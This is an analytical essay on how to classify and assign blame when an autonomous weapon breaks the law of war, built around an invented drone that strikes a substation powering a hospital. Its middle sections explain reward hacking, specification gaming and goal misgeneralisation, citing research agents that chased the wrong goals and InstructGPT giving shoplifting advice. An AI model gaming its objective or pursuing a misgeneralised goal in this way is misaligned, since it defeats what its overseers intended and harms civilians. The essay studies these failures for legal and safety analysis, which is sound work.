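# When an autonomous weapon does what it was told but breaks the law: specification gaming, malfunction and blame

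## What can go wrong with an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The United States Department of Defense uses nearly those words, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat its definition as the standard view, shared by many other states, campaign groups and scholars. The definition is broad enough to include landmines and missiles that home in on radar signals, so an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence.

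In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains how such weapons work. Sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal. If the reading matches a stored description of a type of target (a "target profile"), the weapon strikes. The person who activates it therefore knows roughly what sort of thing it will hit, but not which particular thing, or exactly when and where. At present armed forces mostly use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and a human operator can nearly always step in. The ICRC worries that this is changing as militaries bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

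Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Lundgren and Wood think this definition was far too narrow to be useful, and the ministry has since softened it. But ordinary autonomous weapons do lack the understanding it required. They act on a description of the target that somebody wrote or that came out of training, and they have no separate access to what the people behind it intended.

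No treaty yet covers autonomous weapons as a class. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a set of possible treaty elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In November the convention's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument. It did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under an earlier draft of the elements, the CCW GGE LAWS *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, which matters for deciding who is to blame.

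### Three rules of attack

The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others, and three of its rules come up constantly.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An enemy military radar qualifies by its nature, whereas a hotel qualifies by its use, and only while troops are staying in it.

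Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The judgment depends on what the planners could reasonably foresee before the attack, rather than on the number of people killed. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, including the knock-on effects of damage to civilian infrastructure.

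Precautions are the steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes clear that the attack would break either of the other two rules. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that puts civilians in the least danger.

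All of this assumes that someone knows what is about to happen. With an autonomous weapon, that person has to judge before activating it. In the ICRC's view, they must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee. This standard is demanding, and the ICRC accepts that states disagree about some of the questions underlying it, such as when an "attack" with one of these weapons begins.

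### Malfunction, error, misuse and specification gaming

The ICRC also wants users to consider "any risk of error, malfunction or other unintended consequences". That wording may be enough for a commander deciding whether to launch, but it is too broad for deciding afterwards who was at fault, so the terms need precise definitions.

The specification is the whole written and coded statement of what the weapon must do. The objective is the part of the specification that engineers build or train the weapon's software to satisfy, such as a goal, a score or a set of target criteria. An author of the objective is anyone who helped to set it, from the official who wrote the original requirement to the commander who entered the mission settings. An objective usually has several authors.

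A malfunction is a departure of the weapon's hardware or software from its own design. An error is a person's mistaken input, reading or decision. Misuse is knowing use of the weapon for an unlawful or unapproved purpose. Specification gaming happens when a weapon satisfies its objective as stated in a way that defeats what the authors wanted. The word "gaming" suggests cunning, but none is needed: software that compares numbers and takes the highest will do it without any representation of what the numbers were for. (Engineers and philosophers have longer stories about what counts as a weapon's "design", and the boundary of malfunction moves with them.)

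These terms overlap in one case. An engineer who leaves something out of an objective has made a mistake, so there may well be an error behind a case of specification gaming, perhaps one made years before the launch. From here on, "error" means a mistake in operating the weapon, unless it is described as an error in the objective.

An autonomous weapon that malfunctions is still an autonomous weapon. Definitions usually refer to what a weapon "can" do, and Lundgren and Wood point out that a regulation that uses such a definition, read strictly, would not cover a broken weapon. They add the words "if properly functioning" to close this gap. This seems right, since otherwise a fault could exempt a weapon from the rules just when people most need them.

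### The substation

In an invented example, a commander sends a drone to silence four enemy radars. Its planning software compares the available plans and carries out the one with the highest score. A plan gains 10 points for each radar that stops transmitting and loses 1 point for each munition used. It also loses 100 points for striking anything labelled civilian by the drone's classifier, the part of the software that labels what the sensors detect.

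One munition will destroy either one radar or the electrical substation that powers all four radars. The classifier has no civilian label for substations.

| Plan | Radars silenced | Munitions | Civilian penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the radars one by one | +40 | −4 | 0 | 36 |
| Hit the substation | +40 | −1 | 0 | 39 |
| Hit the substation, if the classifier labelled it civilian | +40 | −1 | −100 | −61 |

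The drone hits the substation, which also supplies a hospital. Suppose the expected civilian harm from cutting the hospital's power is excessive compared with the advantage of shutting down the radars, so the strike breaks the rule of proportionality.

The authors set the civilian penalty at 100 points, and anything above 3 would have put the radars first, but the calculation never included it. The problem was therefore not simply that they undervalued civilians. The radars ranked second because of a deduction for munitions, which was a sensible way to save them. Without that deduction, the two plans would have tied at 40.

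Adding the missing label would change the drone's choice but would not fully fix its scoring. A substation that feeds four military radars may well be a military objective by use, so "civilian" is arguably the wrong label for it. The more serious problem is that the penalty applies only to things the drone strikes, and the drone never strikes the hospital. Even if a classifier labelled every object on the map correctly, the score would leave out the patients because it has no term for indirect harm. The law does take indirect harm into account, and its rule about choosing between targets points to the radars if hitting them one by one would bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians.

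The attacker can reasonably argue that the advantage of each strike may be judged in light of the whole assault. The ICRC accepts this for a similar mission, in which loitering weapons (which circle over an area until they find a target) attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defence system. The example assumes that the harm is excessive even when the advantage is judged this way.

A tighter rule on targets would have kept the drone away from the substation. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, because the status of other objects can change before the weapon strikes. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon. The rule would still have allowed the drone to attack the radars, which are military by nature.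 States have not agreed to such a rule, and the ICRC complains that the experts' text no longer includes it.

### The same strike, four other ways

Suppose engineers notice the gap and give the classifier its label, so that the substation plan scores −61. They also allow the drone to attack the radars' own field generators. Staff officers approve an area that contains only those generators, an operator enters it as the search area, and the software treats all power equipment inside it as military. The drone can still destroy the substation.

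It might malfunction. A memory fault changes one digit in the coordinates of the drone's search area. The area now covers the substation, and the drone attacks the power equipment there.

An error occurs if the memory works but the operator types that same wrong digit. The weapon then stores the same search area as it would with the faulty memory, and its flight is identical from launch onward.

The misuse case uses the original score, with the label still missing. A commander knows that the drone will select the substation. He also knows about the hospital and wants it to lose power, so he launches the drone. The software runs through the same plans as in the specification gaming case and arrives at the same 39.

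The remaining cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues a goal it learned in training that differs from the one it was given. In this version of the example, the label is restored and the search area is removed. Engineers have trained the drone by trial and error in simulated exercises, rewarding it according to the repaired score. In every exercise the radars drew their power from military generators parked beside them, so wrecking the nearest large piece of power equipment always earned a good score, and the drone learned to do that. No exercise included a civilian substation, so the penalty never corrected the habit, and when the drone is sent to war it attacks the substation.

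Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with specification gaming, since in both cases a working machine does something nobody wanted. Scoring the strike under the stated objective distinguishes them. The strike scores 39 in the specification gaming case, which beats the alternative, but −61 in the goal misgeneralisation case, where the drone carries it out anyway.

The same transformers burn and the same wards lose power in all of these cases, so someone inspecting the ruins of the substation could not tell the cases apart. Investigators with access to the drone's records could do better, but they would sometimes need other evidence too. To distinguish the memory fault from the typing mistake, they would need a record of what the operator entered and the written order to compare it with. Goal misgeneralisation would be harder to identify, because a trained system does not have to calculate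 a score in flight. Investigators would have to work out the score afterwards and probably run the software through altered scenes to find out what goal it was pursuing. Even a complete and accurate log from the drone would not show that the commander wanted the hospital dark, because it would be identical to the log of the innocent launch. The evidence of what he knew and wanted is in his messages and in what his staff remember.

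There are other causes besides these five. The ICRC warns of hacking, false signals sent to deceive a weapon, and unforeseen interactions with other systems, including the enemy's. Causes can also combine, and real accidents are usually harder to classify than invented cases.

### Wiener's warning

People worried about machines carrying out the wrong purpose long before there were drones. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the problem in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* printed the following spring as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He compared such machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales, like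 the broom that keeps fetching water until the sorcerer's apprentice nearly drowns. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy.

He applied the point to war, and thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a "push-button war". Nobody could train such a machine on real wars of that kind, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, which need rules for who has won. If those rules didn't match what a country wanted, the machine might well produce "a nominal victory on points" in which the country lost everything it cared about, including its survival. The drone's 39 against 36 is a small example of such a victory.

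Wiener did not say who should answer for the result. He addressed his warning to the people who supply the purpose, which suggests that they are responsible. But he also rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, draughts programs of his day could beat the people who had programmed them, sometimes with tactics their makers had not foreseen. The better a machine is at finding such tactics, the harder it is to say that whoever set its objective should have foreseen the outcome at the substation.

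People who say that a weapon "did what it was told" usually mean to shift the blame from the machine, or from whoever launched it, to whoever wrote its objective. Their argument depends on whether specification gaming differs from a malfunction in engineering, the law of war, the legal review of new weapons, criminal and contractor liability, and ethics. If it does, the argument also depends on whether the difference is enough to make whoever wrote the objective answerable for what happened to the hospital.

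## What does it mean that a weapon did what it was told?

"It did what it was told" is incomplete until the speaker says which instruction they mean. Before the drone reached the substation, officials, programmers, a commander and an operator had all given it instructions of some kind. The strike followed some of these instructions and broke others.

### Five levels of instruction

The highest level is what the commander wants and what the law of war, made by states, requires. At the substation, the commander wanted four radars silenced, and the law required that this be done without excessive civilian harm. Much of what is wanted and required at this level is never written down, because the people involved take it for granted.

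Below that is the written requirement. Officials in a defence ministry draft it with military staff, the contractor's engineers break it down into detailed requirements, and staff officers add a written order for each mission. Suppose the drone's requirement is to silence enemy radars, use as few munitions as possible and never strike civilian objects.

The third level is the coded objective. For the drone, this is the 10 points per radar, the 1-point deduction per munition and the 100-point penalty. Programmers write the scoring, the people who label images for the classifier determine what it treats as civilian, and the operator enters mission settings such as the search area.

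If engineers trained the weapon, the fourth level is the behaviour it learned. Nobody writes this behaviour directly. It results from the training method, which engineers choose, and the exercises, which other staff design. A planner that only calculates scores has no learned behaviour, so its fourth level is just the program that picks the option with the highest score.

The physical result comes last. Nobody writes this either, and wind, terrain, worn parts and the enemy all affect it. A bad result is weak evidence that anything broke. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) point out in *On malfunctioning software* that an anti-aircraft missile in good working order can still miss.

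AI researchers usually use fewer levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses three: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they build the system with, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. For weapons, it makes sense to split the design objective in two, since the people who write the requirement and the people who write the code often work for different organisations.

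### Where conformity ends

The table below compares the same strike with the first four levels for each cause already described and for a new one, a coding slip. A programmer types a plus sign where the civilian penalty needs a minus, so the substation plan scores 40 − 1 + 100 = 139. In the last four rows, the engineers have already noticed the gap in the original score, and the written requirement or order puts the substation off limits.

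| Cause of the strike | Did the commander want it and the law allow it? | Does it fit the written requirement or order? | Does it fit the coded objective and settings? | Does it fit the learned or programmed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Commander yes, law no | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specification gaming | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding slip | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Operator types a wrong digit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
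| Goal misgeneralisation | No | No | No | Yes |
| Memory fault | No | No | No | No |

The second row is marked "yes" for the written requirement because a substation that powers military radars is arguably a military objective, and the requirement covered only strikes on civilian objects. In the last row, the program would have kept the drone away if it had used the digits the operator entered.

In every row but the last, somebody could truthfully say that the drone did what it was told, including the operator who typed the wrong digit and the commander who wanted the hospital dark. The phrase therefore identifies specification gaming only if the speaker says which level they mean.

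It is more useful to find the step where the answer changes from "no" to "yes". That is where an instruction got lost on its way down, so investigators can see whose work to examine first. Those people may have done nothing wrong, since an official can draft a requirement as carefully as anyone could and still leave something out.

### Failing while meeting the specification

Engineers have long recognized that a system can meet its specification and still fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out definitions that specialists had been working on since 1980. Under these definitions, a system's function is what people intend it to do. A system fails when the service it delivers stops implementing that function, either because the service doesn't comply with the specification or because the specification didn't describe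 the function adequately.

Engineers call the second kind of cause a specification fault. It may be an omission or a mistaken inclusion, such as an unwarranted assumption. The missing term for indirect harm in the drone's score is an omission. The fault was there from the day the programmers finished the score, but it was what engineers call dormant until a mission involved a substation.

The deduction for munitions is harder to classify. Avižienis and colleagues define a class of deliberate decisions, often trade-offs made to save money or keep up performance, that people recognise as faults only after something has gone wrong. The deduction might belong there, although nobody would have called it a fault if the score had also counted the patients.

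On this account, the substation strike is a failure even though the drone satisfied its specification. But the account depends heavily on the word "intend", and the ministry, the contractor and the commander may have intended slightly different things. The engineers concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable" for reasons like this.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, puts less weight on failure. A diagram in Leveson (2004), *Software System Safety*, shows a chemical reactor that had an accident even though no component failed. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave every control where it was if anything went wrong in the plant. One day a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst, when it was only beginning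 to increase the cooling. The computer sounded the alarm and left the cooling low, as required, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

Avižienis and colleagues would call this a failure of the whole system. Leveson says that nothing failed, but she is talking about the parts, so they don't disagree about what happened. The usual remedy is to install a spare, but the trade magazine *Control* reports Leveson's view that industry has to move beyond its traditional reliance on redundancy. A second computer with the same program would have frozen the cooling water flow too, and a backup planner on the drone would calculate the same 39.

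Requirements can also go wrong when programmers translate them into code, even if nobody makes a typing error. Leveson (2011) describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its software blocked the thrust reversers while the plane was in the air, which is a sensible requirement. Software can't observe directly whether a plane is in the air, so the programmers defined it by sensor readings. After touchdown the plane skimmed over the water and the readings still met that definition, so the reversers stayed locked when the pilots needed them.

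The car industry covers the two kinds of hazard in separate safety standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" of a car's electrical and electronic systems, meaning a failure or behaviour that departs from the design intent. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when the function works as designed, because the specification is incomplete or because the sensors and algorithms can't handle some road situations. A broken wire that disables an automatic brake falls under ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies if the brake works as designed but nobody specified how it should respond to an overturned lorry.

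Neither standard governs weapons, but by analogy the memory fault belongs under ISO 26262 and the substation score under ISO 21448. Car makers need to manage both kinds of problem, but they look for them in different ways, because component failure rates can't be used to find situations the designers never thought of. Engineering therefore distinguishes malfunction from specification gaming. The distinction matters for prevention, but it doesn't justify excusing a system because it met its specification.

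### Can software malfunction at all?

Some philosophers think that software never malfunctions, and that what people call a malfunction is somebody's design error. If they are right, it is much easier to defend the claim that blame belongs to whoever wrote the instructions.

Alan Turing drew an early version of the underlying distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to people who said that machines can't make mistakes. He separated errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion can arise only once people attach a meaning to the machine's output. For example, a machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" may have no mechanical or electrical fault, but what it types is false.

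The memory fault is an error of functioning. In the specification gaming case, the drone's arithmetic is correct, and 39 is more than 36. The error arises only when someone takes "highest score" to mean "best plan".

Floridi and colleagues sort malfunctions differently. An artefact dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has a harmful and avoidable side effect, like an oven that cooks well but scorches the floor.

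They argue that a copy of a program can't dysfunction, because every copy contains the same instructions and any difference in performance comes from the hardware. In their example, someone means to write a program that multiplies x by y but mistakenly writes one that adds them. Each copy adds correctly, so the software works according to its actual design, and they hold the designer responsible. A single copy can't misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. At most, a whole type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, if it has a side effect that a comparable type could avoid while doing the same job.

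The drone fits that last description. It silenced all four radars, but with a better-designed score it would have used three more munitions and silenced them without cutting off the hospital. If the drone had only one munition left, it would have had no comparable way to silence the radars. The harm would then have been unavoidable, and by this test the software wouldn't even have misfunctioned. The strike would still have been unlawful if the expected harm was excessive, because the attacker could have called it off. The test was built for ovens and cameras and doesn't account for that option.

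Floridi and colleagues treat coding errors as design errors, which puts the misplaced plus sign in the multiplication example in the same category as the missing hospital. Avižienis and colleagues would say that the software with the plus sign doesn't comply with its specification, while the original score did. Some disagreement about the label is unsurprising, since Fresco and Primiero (2013) had already argued in *Miscomputation* that the usual notion of malfunction covers only one type of computing error.

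The disagreement is about what counts as the design. If the code is the design, software can never depart from it, and it makes no sense to define malfunction as a departure of "hardware or software" from the design. The definition works only if the design is the detailed requirements the programmers were trying to implement, in which case a coding error is a malfunction.

There is a practical reason to prefer this reading. A reviewer can find the plus sign by putting the code next to the detailed requirement, without asking anyone what they wanted. The same comparison would never turn up the missing hospital, because both documents leave it out. (The Warsaw software sits somewhere in between, since "in the air" is too loose for a simple comparison.)

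*Can't Software Malfunction?* (De Haas and Houkes, 2025) rejects the whole argument that software can't malfunction. They say the argument assumes that software is a self-contained unit and that engineers use it to control a machine completely, and that neither is true of current practice. Software has become too complex for any technique to locate every fault reliably, and many other people and programs come between an engineer's code and the running machine. Performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. A summary of the paper on the website Understanding Software (2025) adds that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why, or who could have anticipated it.

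This seems to be the better view of a modern weapon, which may run code from many suppliers. But even someone who sides with Floridi and colleagues should be careful about blame, because "design error" might mean that the designer was careless or just that the design led to a bad result, and their argument establishes only the second. De Haas and Houkes note that the no-malfunction view would give software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts. Showing that engineers deserve those responsibilities would take a separate argument.

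### When a better score is a worse result

AI researchers have tried to state precisely when an objective invites trouble. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start with two scores. The proxy is the score the system actually works to improve, and the true score measures what people really want. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J is the total score that a policy can expect to earn. The two scores are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

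J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true score.

In the drone example, the proxy is the score in its software. Suppose the true score deducts a further 50 for the expected harm to the patients. Hitting the radars one by one earns 36 on both scores. Hitting the substation earns 39 on the proxy and 39 − 50 = −11 on the true score. Switching from the radars to the substation raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true score by 47, so the pair is hackable.

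Leaving something out of a score doesn't always have this effect. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. The scores are unhackable if the owner rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, but hackable if the owner rewards it only for the attic. In the second case, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms by 2 to 1. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing included. The hospital fails that test because the omitted harm outweighs all four radars.

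Their main theorem is much stricter. If a system can choose any policy, including policies that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores is constant and so ranks all policies equally. An invented example shows that ranking all the definite outcomes correctly isn't enough.

| | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
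| Silence the radars safely | 10 | 10 |
| Fly home without firing | 1 | 9 |
| Hit the hospital | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of silencing the radars or hitting the hospital | 5 | 5 |

The proxy ranks the three definite outcomes correctly, but it scores flying home almost as low as hitting the hospital, so the gamble outscores flying home by 5 to 1. On the true score, flying home is ahead by 9 to 5.

Hackability is therefore a property of a pair of scores and a set of options, and a weapon can have a hackable objective for years without doing anything wrong. Nearly everyone who has written an objective has written a hackable one, so finding one after an accident gives a court very little evidence that the person who wrote it was careless.

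The theorem is more helpful for deciding what to do beforehand. For a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxies always exist. The ICRC's proposed rule would take the substation off the drone's list of permitted targets, which would remove the bad option without anyone having to assign the patients a point value.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival definition, which compares the system with a base policy, such as what people normally do. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true score under the base policy. A reasonable proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true score than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

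For a weapon, the natural base policy is the conduct of a human targeting team. If the team would have hit the radars, the drone's score of −11 against the team's 36 counts as reward hacking. If the team habitually bombed substations near hospitals, the drone would have done no worse than the team, and the same strike would not count as reward hacking. This comparison may be a fair way to measure whether automation has made things worse, but it can't be used to judge whether the strike was acceptable.

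### What training does to the phrase

So far we have been able to look up what the drone was told, at least in its code. This is much harder with a trained weapon, and goal misgeneralisation is the clearest case.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated world. The agent gained points for each correct sphere and lost points for each wrong one. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random. It did so even though its inputs included its past rewards and penalties.

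The agent's trainers had made no mistake in the reward. But in training, visiting the spheres in the right order and following the bot had earned the same points, so the feedback didn't determine which goal the agent would learn.

Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from ordinary incompetence. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map because its abilities had stopped working. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, which can do more damage. Making the system more competent may not help, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that better planning can worsen the problem if the goal is wrong.

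The drone that learned to wreck the nearest large piece of power equipment is in the same position as the agent. Its engineers "told" it about civilian objects by writing a penalty for hitting them, and the strike, which scored −61, was disobedient by that standard. But they also "told" it things through the exercises, every one of which had rewarded an attack on the nearest power equipment, so in that sense the drone did exactly as it was told. Both readings are plausible, and the phrase "did what it was told" gives no way to choose between them.

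This is also a problem for the claim that blame shifts to whoever wrote the objective. The people who wrote the repaired score included the penalty that should have protected the substation. The people who built the exercises left out civilian substations, and they may not have written any of the objective.

More varied exercises would help. In another experiment, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Shah and colleagues trained one version in short episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around. In longer tests it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. A version trained in episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem. But somebody has to think of the right variation in advance, and every training programme holds many things fixed without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues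 admit that they designed many of their examples to produce the effect, so the experiments don't show how often it would happen in practice.

Experts can find a case impossible to classify even with the facts available. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting despite training meant to make it harmless. They first suggest that it had learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who graded its answers were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such advice. In that case the feedback was wrong, and the example isn't goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues leave the matter open. Investigators of a weapon would likewise need to know what its trainers rewarded, which may differ from what is written in the scoring document.

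Writers on weapons often skip this step. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, invent a scenario for each kind of failure. In one clear case, a weapon tasked with reducing the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and fireworks because its objective measured noise. In another, a surveillance drone tracks aid convoys instead of the enemy. They call this goal misgeneralisation, but the drone might have the right goal and be bad at recognising convoys. In a third, which they call specification gaming, a weapon gradually learns to attack bridges and power plants. They don't say how its stated objective would score those attacks, so goal misgeneralisation would explain it equally well.

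### Is legality an unwritten requirement?

One could argue that none of this matters, because an unlawful strike is never what the weapon was told to do. A customer who orders soup doesn't need to add that it should contain no glass, and every specification for a weapon likewise includes an unwritten requirement to act lawfully. On this view, the drone malfunctioned because it broke that requirement, and anyone who says it met its specification has read the specification too literally.

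Avižienis and colleagues lend this some support, since they judge failure by what people intended rather than by what they wrote down. Floridi and colleagues resist a similar move. They discuss a film camera that took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user, and they prefer to treat safety as a constraint on how the camera does its job rather than as part of its function. If its full function were to take pictures without harming anyone, the camera would have failed to perform it. They argue that this definition would also have to exclude smoke, foul smells, distracting noises, interference with other appliances and so on without end, which would make the concept of a function too unwieldy to use.

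That reply is less convincing for weapons, because the law of war is a limited body of rules and "lawful" is a single condition, though it may be hard to apply.

A bigger problem is that legality depends on more than what the weapon does. Suppose two identical drones destroy two identical substations, but only the second commander has good reason to believe that the hospital is empty. The second strike may well be lawful. If unlawful strikes are malfunctions, then only the first drone malfunctioned, even though an engineer would find no difference between them. The argument would also turn misuse into malfunction, since it implies that a rifle malfunctions when a soldier murders a prisoner with it, which nobody believes.

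Its defenders could limit the unwritten line to targets that the weapon selects for itself in a use its authors approved. That would exclude the rifle and the commander who wanted the hospital dark. But "malfunction" would still cover the missing hospital, the misplaced plus sign, the bad habit from training and the faulty memory. Anyone who had to fix the weapon, or find out who could have prevented the strike, would need new words to tell these apart.

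Legality is a requirement at the highest of the five levels, whether or not anyone writes it down. An unlawful strike by the drone is therefore a failure, in Avižienis and colleagues' sense, even when every part of the weapon followed its design. The manufacturer can't excuse the strike by saying that nobody told it the weapon had to be lawful, but its engineers can still truthfully say that nothing malfunctioned.

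Writing down the legal requirement does not by itself change what the weapon does. Suppose an official adds a sentence to the requirement: "The system shall comply with the law of war." If the score stays the same, so does the strike, but the strike now breaks the written requirement. The gap is now between that requirement and the points a programmer used to represent it.

Probably no programmer could. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say it appears impossible to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case, and they compare the task to drafting laws with no loopholes. They are writing about ethics, but proportionality requires the same kind of case-by-case judgment. The sentence is also too general for a reviewer to check the code against, so the missing hospital still doesn't count as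 a coding error. But the sentence does make the programmer look at fault, and it doesn't make the hospital any safer.

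## How have real accidents and AI tests been classified?

The causes were given in the substation example, but real investigators have to work backwards from the damage to find them. They rarely have all the evidence they want, and how they classify an accident often depends on what they managed to collect.

### What investigators need

Investigators most obviously need a log of what the sensors measured, which settings the weapon had stored, how its software labelled each object and when it fired. They can use it to find out whether people misread a system that was working properly, as the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes did before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a log holds only what its designers chose to record, and it will list a bus as a tank if a failing sensor misidentified it.

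Investigators also need the exact objective and settings that the weapon had on the day, which are hard to establish because engineers keep changing software during a war. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, says the American Patriot air-defence system was modified six times during the 1991 Gulf conflict. With the right version, investigators can calculate how the strike scored against the alternatives and compare the code with the written requirement. To learn what the designers wanted, which is half the definition of specification gaming, they also need design papers or testimony, and people may remember their intentions differently after an accident.

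A replay feeds the recorded inputs to an undamaged copy of the weapon. If the copy carries out the same strike, a one-off hardware fault probably wasn't the cause. But the result depends on where the replay starts. In the memory-fault version of the substation strike, an undamaged drone given the order as the operator typed it will avoid the substation. If investigators load the corrupted coordinates from the log, the undamaged drone will attack, and they may wrongly conclude that the hardware was fine. A replay also can't distinguish specification gaming from a coding slip, goal misgeneralisation or a mistyped digit, because an undamaged copy repeats the strike in all four cases.

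The remaining test is to change the objective and run the mission again. If engineers deduct 50 points for harm to the patients and the drone then attacks the radars, the original objective affected the choice of target. This test works well for a planner that calculates scores in flight, but a trained weapon would need retraining, and engineers would then be testing a different weapon.

Even a clear result needs careful interpretation, because the test identifies one change that would have prevented the accident, and most accidents could have been prevented in several ways. When the operator typed the wrong digit, the drone's software was treating all power equipment in the search area as military, so the civilian penalty never applied. If engineers remove that setting, the score for the substation plan drops back to −61 and the drone does not attack it. Changing the objective prevents the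 strike, even though the error that day was a typing mistake.

A military inquiry would find it hard to establish with confidence that a strike was specification gaming. Investigators would have to show that the weapon followed its design and that the strike satisfied the stated objective at least as well as the result its writers intended. They would also need evidence that the writers wanted something else, and that a different objective would have removed the behaviour.

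### What gets in the way

Sometimes the evidence was never recorded. The Patriot had no built-in data recorder in 1991. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders chose not to use them because they believed the recorders could shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used them and sent the US Army data that revealed a serious fault. A munition that explodes on its target destroys its own memory, and the wreckage may be in enemy territory.

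Sometimes evidence about an accident exists but is not made public. After an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers in 2007, a board of inquiry completed its work, but the government did not publish the report despite the defence minister's promise of transparency, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). An opposition party was still asking for the report under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. According to the party's statement in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*, Sisulu told Parliament that because the matter was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked. The British Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* withholds further details about an aircraft that a Patriot shot down in 2003 because the families of the two dead airmen asked the ministry not to release them.

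The investigators may also have a stake in the weapon. The Patriot's project manager claimed that it had succeeded against 70 percent of Iraqi Scud missiles, but auditors checked two of the main documents behind this claim and found that neither supported it, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). This doesn't prove bad faith, but it suggests that outsiders should check managers' conclusions about their own weapons.

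Official vocabulary is a less obvious obstacle to classification. In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, borrows the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of a "failure". The definition covers a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed" and lists causes including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, enemy decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Specification gaming would count as a failure, since the weapon didn't perform as intended, but the list does not include a badly written objective. The department's term "unintended engagement" is equally broad. Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) quotes a definition that covers damage to people or objects that the weapon's operators did not intend to target, whatever the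 reason. These terms are useful to a commander who wants to prevent bad outcomes of every kind, but an inquiry can apply them correctly without establishing what happened inside the weapon.

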